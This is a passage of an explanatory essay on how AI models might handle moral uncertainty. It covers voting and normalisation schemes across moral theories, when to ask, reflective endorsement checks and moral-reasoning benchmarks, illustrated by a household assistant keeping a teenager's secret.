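Another reply is to ignore views below some threshold, such as 5%. This has the same problem as following the most likely view, since a view with a credence of 20% would be ignored if the designer divided it into five versions of 4% each.

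Normalising the scales limits a view's influence more systematically, but it gives a view on which very little is at stake as much influence as one on which a great deal is. Some limit of this kind seems wise for an assistant that learns its scores from data, because an error in fitting the model could easily produce one enormous score.

### Agents that let moral theories vote

Philosophers usually discuss single decisions, but an assistant has to make a long series of them. Ecoffet and Lehman adapted the rules to reinforcement learning. They gave each moral theory its own reward function and tested two ways of finding a policy that gives each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the scale of its rewards.

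In Nash voting, each theory has its own voter, and all the voters have the same budget. At every step, each voter spends some of its budget for or against the actions. The agent multiplies each vote by its credence in that voter's theory and takes the action with the highest total. The voters learn by competing to get the best results for their own theories.

In variance voting, the votes come directly from the theories' scores. If *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total that theory *i* expects from action *a* in situation *s*, *C*ᵢ is the credence in that theory, and *μ*ᵢ(*s*) is its average score for the actions available there, the agent picks the action with the highest

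Σ *C*ᵢ × (*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *μ*ᵢ(*s*)) / *σ*ᵢ.

Here *σ*ᵢ measures how far apart the theory's scores for different actions typically are across all the situations the agent meets. Dividing by *σ*ᵢ removes the arbitrary unit of those scores.

Averaging over many situations also lets the agent respond to unusually high stakes. Suppose the assistant faces ten two-way choices. The parents' view always puts the gap between the options at 1. The confidentiality view puts it at 10 for the daughter's secret and 1 for the other nine choices. The typical spreads, *σ*, are then 0.5 and about 1.65. For the secret, the parents' view contributes 0.6 × 1/0.5 = 1.2 in favour of telling, and the confidentiality view contributes 0.4 × 10/1.65 ≈ 2.4 against, so the assistant stays silent. In the other nine choices, the parents' view outweighs the confidentiality view by 1.2 to about 0.24 wherever the two conflict.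 Dividing all the confidentiality view's scores by ten would not change these results.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested Nash voting and variance voting in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In the simplest, a trolley will hit *X* people unless the agent diverts it towards one person. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes. With Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence determined the action regardless of *X*, because each theory's voter used its whole budget on the one decision. When the agent faced two such dilemmas in a row without knowing the second in advance, the voters sometimes saved their budgets for higher stakes. With variance voting, the choice depended on *X* in both versions.

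The next test added a compromise. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. The table uses Ecoffet and Lehman's scores for the case with five people on the main track. The last row gives each theory a credence of 50% and normalises the scores for this case alone.

| | Push the man | Divert towards two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −5 |
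| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Variance-voting total | −0.20 | 0.39 | −0.20 |

Diverting the trolley is second best on both theories, and it wins as long as the credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%. Nash voting almost never chose it. Instead, it chose the top option of whichever theory had the higher credence, even if the difference was slight. When the voters trained without knowing which theory they would face, they sometimes compromised.

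Variance voting has a different weakness, which is that adding an option neither theory would ever recommend can change the agent's choice. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option to the simple trolley problem, which scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. This often changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The −300 greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian scores, so the difference between one death and five shrinks to almost nothing after normalisation. With five people on the track, and scores again normalised for this case alone, the extra option raises the utilitarian credence needed to divert the trolley from just over 50% to about 89%.

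The family's assistant could make the same mistake if its list of actions included publishing the secret online. A designer can delete an option that is worse than another on every view, but Ecoffet and Lehman say it isn't obvious how to extend this to more complicated cases. Nash voting was immune to the doomsday option, though its training was often unstable.

These were toy problems with two theories and handwritten scores. The experiments show clearly how the methods fail, but not which method would do better in a home. The designer also had to supply the credences. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents that could accept new credences without retraining, but left the question of how an agent might revise them from experience to future work.

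### Newer methods

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks the moral theories, so it doesn't need a common unit to compare them. A higher-ranked theory takes priority over every theory below it, however much is at stake under the lower ones. In the paper's running example, stealing insulin is best under a utilitarian theory, but waiting is best under an absolute rule against theft. If the rule ranks first, the agent waits. Theories can share a rank when the people concerned have no preference between them, but the planner then needs another procedure to choose a policy. The ranking is easy to explain and needs no exact credences. However, a trivial breach of a first-ranked rule outweighs a disaster under the second-ranked theory, which is much like fanaticism with the dominant theory chosen in advance.

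Szabo and Modgil adjust the credence in each moral theory to the situation. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many diabetics may need. The utilitarian case for saving the insulin depends on the blockade continuing, and the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict that well. They therefore multiply the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 for the insulin room and leave it unchanged for the patient's room. They also suggest lowering the credence in rule-based theories in situations the rules didn't anticipate, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park where vehicles are forbidden.

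Using separate credences for each action can lead a robot to choose an action that every theory ranks below another. In an invented case, the insulin scores 20 and the patient 10 under one theory, and they score 1 and 0 under another. With equal credences for the patient, the patient's total is 5. If the first theory's credence for the insulin drops from 0.5 to 0.05 and the insulin's two credences are then rescaled to add up to 1, the insulin's total is about 2.7. The robot therefore saves the patient, even though the insulin scores higher under both theories. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can produce this result, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled.

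They think the reversal may be reasonable, because methods that ignore context miss something. An alternative is to keep the moral credences fixed and correct the forecast. If the insulin has only a one-in-ten chance of being needed, a utilitarian would score it at 2 instead of 20 and would favour the patient too. This keeps factual doubts separate from moral ones, and seems better when the robot can estimate its own reliability. When it can't, changing the credences may be a workable shortcut.

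### When to ask

The assistant may also be able to ask someone before it decides. Suppose asking lowers the score by 0.1 and the answer settles which view is right. There is a 60% chance that the assistant will then tell the mother, for a score of 1, and a 40% chance that it will stay silent, for a score of 0. The expected score of asking is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.5. This is the same whether telling scores −10 or −1 on the second view, because the assistant never tells when the second view is right. It is higher than the expected score of the best choice without asking, which is 0 for silence on the original scale and 0.2 for telling on the reduced one.

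The scale also matters when the adviser's answer might be wrong. If an adviser who is right 80% of the time recommends telling, the credence in the parents' view rises from 60% to about 86%. On the original scale, that is still below the 91% needed to justify telling, so the assistant would stay silent whatever the adviser said, and asking would gain nothing. On the reduced scale, asking is worth 0.3, slightly more than telling at once. An adviser who is right only 60% of the time isn't worth asking on either scale.

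Asking also fails if the decision can't wait. If the mother is about to meet the head teacher, an answer tomorrow will be too late. Asking is worse than silence once delay and inconvenience reduce its value by more than 0.6 on the original scale.

The person asked may also lack the authority to settle the question. The mother can say whether she wants to know her daughter's secrets, but that doesn't determine whether her daughter is entitled to keep them. Even asking the mother a general question might give the secret away. It is more useful to ask the daughter, who can release the assistant from her request. If she agrees that it may tell her mother, the second view no longer counts against telling, and the assistant can act without deciding which view is right. If she refuses, the moral question is still unresolved, but the assistant has lost little by asking.

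### Caution and reversible steps

If nobody can answer, the assistant could choose the option whose worst score is least bad. In the original case this means silence, which scores 0 at worst. If the parents' view instead scored telling at 0 and silence at −1, the gap between them and the difference in expected choiceworthiness would stay the same. But on the reduced scale, telling and silence would both score −1 at worst, and the cautious rule wouldn't favour either. The rule's result therefore depends on each view's zero point as well as its unit.

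Caution can also support opposite actions. Companies that alert parents when a teenager's intent is ambiguous are trying to avoid missing a warning, while an assistant that keeps quiet is trying to avoid betraying the teenager's trust. Keeping quiet can do harm even if it feels neutral, because a classmate may be hurting the girl and could continue for as long as nobody is told.

Asking which steps can be undone is often more useful. If the assistant stays silent today, it can still tell the mother tomorrow, but it can't take back what it has told her. That favours silence for a day or two, provided the assistant uses the time to find out more, such as by asking the girl whether anyone in the class is hurting her. Waiting loses this advantage if nothing is likely to change before the decision comes up again.

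The assistant can also look for an option that does fairly well on both views. Suppose that urging the daughter to tell her mother by Sunday scores +0.6 on the parents' view and −0.5 on the confidentiality view. Its expected score is 0.36 − 0.2 = 0.16 on the original scale and 0.36 − 0.02 = 0.34 on the reduced one. It scores higher than telling or staying silent on both scales, so the assistant can choose it without settling how the scales compare.

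### How people and language models treat refusing to choose

Surveys that force a choice can hide that people would rather not decide. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2021) showed two groups 15 pairs of patients and asked which patient in each pair should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient. The 62 in the other could also flip a coin, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers, about 30%.

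Splitting the coin flips evenly between the two patients does not reproduce the forced group's results, as it should if a flip meant that someone had no preference between the patients. In the forced group, 83% of answers favoured the more popular patient in each pair. In the group that could flip a coin, the figure was 77% with the flips split evenly and 89% with the flips left out. The difference was greatest on the tenth question, where 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did so, 22 chose one patient and five chose the other. In the forced group, 54 people chose the patient favoured by the 22, and six chose the other.

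Many of the people who flipped a coin probably had a slight preference but didn't think it should decide who got the kidney. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when they had to pick a patient, but most preferred to flip a coin when that was an option. A system trained on the forced choices would learn a firm rule against the heavier drinker that most people would not apply if they could flip a coin instead.

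In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations for why 106 people chose to flip a coin between two patients. The best-fitting model for 29 people was one in which they flip when the patients are too similar. For 22 it was one in which they flip when both patients seem deserving, and for 30 it was a neural network that offers no explanation. With only 20 answers per person, some of these matches may be due to chance. Still, no single explanation worked for everyone, so a system can't assume that indecision always means a tie.

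Language models' choices vary much less than people's. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 14 such pairs, 60 times each. The models chose the less popular patient in between 0.24% and 6.19% of their answers, compared with 17.31% for people. That comparison is of limited use, since one model answering 60 times is more like one consistent person than like 60 different people.

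Their test of indecision is more informative. When offered a coin flip, the models rarely took it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did. Replacing the coin flip with statements such as "I need more information" made little difference overall.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models on 3,960 answers from people who could flip a coin instead of choosing. The best model's accuracy on new answers rose from 45% to 66%. The models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the models saw the patients' details but not who was answering. Still, the results show that a system can learn to express uncertainty without learning when to do so. For the family's assistant,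 asking for help in the right cases therefore matters more than how often it asks.

### Whether the spread of preferences is a probability

Every rule that uses credences needs a source for them, and learned preferences are an obvious candidate. Szabo and Modgil treat a theory's credence as the share of people who support it, and Ecoffet and Lehman mention a survey of stakeholders as one possible source. If 60 of 100 parents think the mother should know, using that share as the credence gives their view a 60% chance of being right.

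How much we can learn from those answers depends on how the parents reached them. Suppose the two views seem equally likely at first, and each parent judges independently and is right 55% of the time. A split of 60 to 40 then makes the majority view about 98% likely to be right, because 20 extra votes multiply the odds by 0.55/0.45 twenty times. If the 60 had all got their opinion from one newspaper article and the 40 had all got theirs from another, the two articles would cancel out and leave the probability at 50%. If the parents share a prejudice, their agreement may be no evidence at all.

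The spread of one person's answers isn't a probability either. A mother who says "keep quiet" eight times out of ten may be certain that silence is right but have been distracted twice.

Giving people influence in proportion to their numbers can be fair, but that is a reason for using the shares as voting weights. Treating them as probabilities changes what asking can achieve, because an answer can raise a probability from 60% to nearly 100% but doesn't change the fact that 60 out of 100 parents hold a view.

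The scores raise a similar problem. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) argues against an earlier claim that reinforcement learning is the right framework for ethical agents. It objects that maximising expected reward makes a policy moral only if the reward tracks what is morally good or right. If the assistant's scores come from the family's habits, averaging them carefully doesn't make them moral reasons.

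A designer can at least keep the share of people who hold a view separate from the credence in it, and ask people how sure they are and why. The credence will still be rough, so the designer should try a range of values. Suppose anything from 40% to 80% seems reasonable for the parents' view. On the original scale, silence scores better than telling the mother throughout that range, so a more exact figure would make no difference. On the reduced scale, the better option changes at 50%, so the assistant has a good reason to ask the daughter's permission or urge her to speak first.

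## Checking the model against what people endorse on reflection

Whatever the assistant does about the missed afternoons, it relies on scores it learned from the family's behaviour, and the mother has never seen those scores. A designer can put the learned rule into words, such as "keep a confidence unless someone is in danger", and ask her whether she accepts it. Her first reaction may reflect habit or mood as much as the recorded behaviour does, so the designer also needs some idea of what counts as a considered answer.

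### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known account comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, Rawls starts from considered judgements, which people make when they have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. They should be reasonably well informed and not frightened or upset, and they should have nothing to gain or lose by the answer. They then look for principles that fit these judgements, test the principles against arguments and further cases, and revise principles or judgements until the two agree.

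The mother is angry on the day she finds out about the missed Thursday classes, so her verdict that day doesn't count as a view she endorses on reflection. Some weeks later, she might think that the assistant should keep quiet about a crush, speak up about an overdose, and have told her about the missed classes. "Keep a confidence unless someone is in danger" fits her views on the crush and the overdose, but it fits her view on the classes only if missing them counts as a danger. She could change the principle to "unless someone is in danger or the secret has lasted a week". But then the assistant would have to tell her about the crush after a week, so she may return to the original principle and give up her judgement about the classes.

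Rawls calls a reflective equilibrium narrow if someone has only tidied up their initial opinions, and wide if they have also considered rival principles and the arguments for them. Fitting a rule to a person's choices produces a narrow equilibrium at best, and can turn a consistent prejudice into a principle.

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that even a wide equilibrium might be coherent but false, since nobody has shown that the beliefs people hold most firmly at the start are likely to be true. Defenders reply that a view that has survived comparison with its rivals has some support that an untested view lacks. They add that screening out bad judgements in advance would require a moral theory, which is what the method is meant to help us find.

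A more practical difficulty is that reflection may not lead to one answer. Rawls accepted that even a single person may have no unique equilibrium, and that where the reflection starts or how it proceeds may affect the result. T. M. Scanlon suggests tracing two people's reflections back to where they diverged and asking whether either made a worse decision there. If neither did, both views may be equally justified. That is a reasonable position for a philosopher, but an assistant still has to decide what to do when both views are justified.

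Reflection also does not reliably remove bias. The encyclopedia describes a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

### What a better informed self would want

Other accounts appeal to a hypothetical person. Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton instead appeals to what a fully informed version of a person would want their actual self to want, which may differ from what the informed version would want for itself. A mother who knew everything would have no reason to ask her daughter questions, but she could still advise her less informed self to ask. Michael Smith applied a similar idea to reasons for action, and held that fully rational people would converge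 in what they want.

In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", so far as people's extrapolated wishes agree. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that it is unclear how an AI would work this out. They also worry that a system that inferred our ideal wishes from our behaviour would pursue an estimate nobody could audit.

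Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, raised an older objection to the ideal self, arguing that the approach is unworkable. To compare possible lives fairly, the ideal self has to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives involve not knowing about the alternatives. Someone who has experienced everything can't also know how a sheltered life feels to a person who has known nothing else. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

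Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raised a related worry. A person who could take in so many lives would need a very different character from ours, so it is unclear why her advice should have authority over us. For example, a mother who had lived a thousand childhoods might find three missed classes trivial. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* states the underlying intuition that the ends we use to judge a life must not be completely alien to the person living it.

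Loeb (1995) concluded that philosophers should abandon the whole approach, partly because it asks which desires information would cause someone to have. Information can change a desire without improving it. For example, a vivid film of an operation might put a patient off surgery they need.

Railton's version answers part of the worry about strangers, since the ideal self only gives advice and doesn't have to enjoy the life it recommends. But we still need a reason to trust the advice. A more promising reply is to idealise less. A designer can give the mother time to think and the facts that bear on her decision, such as how teenagers react when someone breaks a confidence. Her answer may not define what is good for her, but it is probably better evidence than what she did at midnight. If several fair ways of informing her lead to different answers, the designer should record that she has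 no settled view.

### Aligning to a role instead of to preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that even informed preferences should be the target. People construct their preferences from values, norms and circumstances. Those preferences sometimes change because a person has learned something, but they can also change through drift, addiction or adaptation to oppression, which leaves them no better informed than before. People have no preference about some choices, and they have some preferences that nobody should help to satisfy. In all these cases, a system needs a further standard to decide which preferences to serve.

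Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using that standard as the target. A system should follow norms suited to its role, and everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate them. For a general assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't claim to be certain what a person wants, and it helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It lets people's values grow without manipulating them, and may refuse to help someone harm others. They still accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost.

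They argue that much existing training already works this way. People who compare chatbot answers for a company usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, and give little weight to their own wishes as users. In an example from the paper, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted stories, but that doesn't show they think it should.

This approach is attractive in the family's case because school counsellors already have norms about confidentiality, which don't depend on how well one mother slept. But a counsellor isn't quite the right comparison, because the parents pay for the assistant and the daughter didn't choose it. Someone has to decide whether the assistant is more like a counsellor, a nanny or a family friend, and that choice could largely determine whether it keeps her secret. A role's norms can also be unjust, as many traditional norms for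 servants and wives were.

The strongest case for using preferences is that they are evidence about which norms are good. A committee could write a sensible-looking norm for home assistants and be wrong about its effects. If teenagers stopped confiding in assistants that followed it, their behaviour would reveal a problem the committee had missed. Behaviour can also express something a person has trouble putting into words. The mother might tell an interviewer that parents have a right to know everything, but she closed her daughter's search history without reading it, which is a good reason to ask her again.

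Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that preferences are useful as data. A defender of preferences could ask what makes a norm good, if not that people would prefer it on reflection. The paper offers this as one possible justification for letting copyright holders veto the stories, and mutual respect as another. The practical work can proceed without settling this disagreement about what ultimately justifies a norm. Either side could use people's choices to propose a rule, then ask those people whether an assistant in this position ought to follow it.

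### Moral graphs and group deliberation

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to collect values directly. Their process, moral graph elicitation, has six steps:

1. A participant chooses a difficult question that a user might ask a chatbot. One option came from the parent of a ten-year-old who wouldn't do his homework, and another from a Christian girl considering an abortion.
2. An interviewer based on GPT-4 asks what the participant would pay attention to when answering. If the participant replies with a slogan, it asks what good thing the slogan protects, or about a time when they acted on it.
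3. The interviewer turns the replies into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant can edit.
4. The participant reads three generated stories, each about someone who moves from one value to another, and judges whether that person became wiser.
5. If most participants who judge a move agree that it is a gain in wisdom, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the context.
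6. PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, picks out the values to which the arrows lead. If one participant judges A wiser than B and another judges D wiser than A, D gains from both judgements.

The researchers ran this with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair position.

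Agreement on such divisive questions is impressive, but the stories may have produced some of it. The researchers had GPT-4 write each one so that the change would seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A simple test would be to write one story in which a character moves from A to B and another in which a character moves from B to A. If participants thought both characters had become wiser, they would be responding to the storytelling.

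The evidence that the values apply beyond the original question is also ambiguous. Participants were about as likely to choose values from a different question (38.3%) as values from their own (38.2%). That could mean the values generalise well, or that they are broad enough to suit almost anything. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the study doesn't show how a system that followed it would behave.

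For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two deliberations on Pol.is, a website where people submit statements and vote on each other's. Participants rated the moral graph process higher on every relevant question, although the researchers were comparing their own method with someone else's. An earlier project that used Pol.is produced principles such as "The AI should always do the right thing", which is easy to support because it gives little guidance.

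Neither process has people talk to each other. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing papers, let them hold small-group discussions and question experts, and then survey them again. Parents deciding on a rule for a school's assistant might hear from a pupil who had nobody to confide in, a situation none of them would have thought to mention in an interview. But they might also defer to whoever speaks most confidently. Organisers can check for this by collecting answers in private before and after the discussion, and again some weeks later.

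### Dialogues that revise one person's values

A family's assistant needs to learn the views of particular people. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that helps someone work out what they mean by a value such as respect. The system groups similar examples of an agent's behaviour. The person sees a typical example from each group and says whether the behaviour is respectful and why. The system then uses a language model to identify features the person may be relying on and to suggest others they might consider. The person accepts or rejects these suggestions and can revise their earlier answers.

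Next, the system looks for the example it is least sure about. If it gives a probability of *p* to "respectful" and *q* to "disrespectful", its uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − |*p* − *q*|.

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1. The system asks the person about the most uncertain example and adds the explanation to the conversation. A language model then uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviour.

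In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples among other agents' orchards was respectful. In another, nine people judged Moral Machine dilemmas. Each person then labelled 50 new scenarios. The system predicted these labels 9–12% more accurately than a version without the reflective dialogue.

This is a modest gain in two small samples from one university. Participants also labelled the scenarios straight after the dialogue, so if the language model had just suggested that ownership of the orchards might matter, some may have used ownership because of the suggestion. That would make their labels easier to predict without making their views more considered. Having participants label the scenarios again a few weeks later would help to separate the effect of suggestion from that of reflection. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment (2024)*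 does give some independent support for reflection, citing research in which prompting consumers to reflect made them report their preferences more accurately.

An assistant could also start such a conversation itself. *AI Alignment Dialogues (2023)* describes a support agent that asks the user about unexpected behaviour. The conversation may begin with a practical matter, such as rescheduling a plan, and move on to what is important to the user. The agent then updates its model of the user or drops the subject. If the father kept dismissing reminders about his daughter's attendance, the assistant could ask whether the reminders came at a bad time before concluding that he didn't care.

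### An endorsement check

A designer can combine these ideas into a direct test of a learned rule:

1. Write the rule in one plain sentence, along with a plausible rival.
2. Prepare about a dozen cases, including several in which the rule would override what the person did in the past. The cases should be invented, because real ones could give away the daughter's secrets.
3. Ask for a verdict on each case before showing the rule or the person's past choice.
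4. Show what the rule would do and where it departs from past behaviour. Let the person keep it, reject it, change it or say they are unsure, and record their reasons.
5. Repeat the check a month later with different wording, a different order and some new cases.

The cases where the rule overrides past behaviour are the most useful, because they distinguish what the mother did from what she thinks she should have done.

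| Her response to being overridden | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps the rule both times | Her past choice was a lapse | Follow the rule |
| She rejects it both times, for a reason that applies elsewhere | The model left something out | Add the missing feature and fit the model again |
| She keeps it at first and rejects it later | A leading question, a passing mood or a change of mind | Ask what changed before relying on either answer |
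| She is unsure both times | She has no settled view | Leave such decisions to her |

Some changes in her answers between the two checks are only noise. If she repeats her answers to such questions 85% of the time, she will probably change about one answer in seven even if her view has stayed the same.

The wording can easily produce the answer the designer hopes for. Most parents would agree that an assistant should respect their daughter's privacy, and most would disagree that it should hide things from them, though both could describe the same rule. Comparing responses to the learned rule and its rival helps to detect this. If the mother accepts the learned rule in nine cases out of ten and its rival in eight of the same ten, she is probably agreeing with whatever she reads. Rewarding the assistant for her approval in the check would also be a mistake, because training would then favour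 rules that sound good.

Fatigue has a similar effect, since pressing "keep" is the quickest way to finish. Participants who dropped out of the heart-transplant study did so after about eight questions, so a dozen cases may need two sittings. The designer can vary the order and include an absurd rule, such as keeping secrets only on Tuesdays, to check whether the participant is still reading.

People also like to appear consistent. If the mother sees her past choice first, she may defend it, and if she has just praised trust, she may feel she has to accept any rule that mentions it. Asking for her verdict first reduces this pressure, and so does telling her that a change of mind is useful. The month's delay gives her time to forget what she said. None of this helps much if she has a stake in the answer, so the designer should ask some questions about another family and run the check separately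 with the daughter, whose secrets the rule governs.

### Verdicts and reasons

A model could pass this check by reaching the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. If the secrets in the test cases were all like the birthday presents, the model might have learned only a rule about surprises, and nobody would notice until the daughter confided something serious.

No set of test cases covers everything that happens in a home, and knowing which considerations a system relies on helps people predict what it will do. The AI company or the parents might reasonably reply that checking its verdicts is enough for familiar cases, since we often trust people's judgement without hearing their reasons, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations.

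Researchers disagree about whether language models can reason about morality. MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark by Chiu and colleagues, scores models' analyses of dilemmas against criteria written by philosophers, and leading models satisfied only about 60–75% of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think this result underrates the models. They asked models to list the points a good analysis should cover, as the philosophers had done. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by three leading models captured 84–89% of the philosophers' points.

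On another set of 100 dilemmas, the models' lists contained 2.26 times as many unmatched points as the philosophers' lists. Many of these points were about how to frame the problem or how certain to be. Without those two categories, the ratio falls to about 1.4.

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. After language models rewrote these criteria, the average score for 13 models rose from 71 to 89. This suggests that the original test was too strict, but more general criteria are also easier to satisfy. A small, 3-billion-parameter model listed 81% of the philosophers' points, not far behind the leading models. Listing relevant considerations may therefore be a fairly easy part of moral reasoning.

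It is harder to test whether a model can weigh the considerations and reach a decision that follows from them. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method doesn't check whether a recommendation follows from the considerations, or whether a model reaches its judgements for the right sort of reasons. They cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues, who argue that current tests show moral performance but not the competence that would justify more confidence.

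A designer can test whether the reasons the family's assistant gives affect what it does. If it says it kept the secret because nobody was in danger, adding a danger to the case should change its verdict. If it still keeps quiet, either it has missed the danger or it was relying on something else. The endorsement check can include the assistant's reasons too. The mother might agree that the assistant should have kept quiet about the Thursdays, then learn that it did so because she is usually busy in the mornings. She would probably want to change the rule, even though she accepts the verdict.
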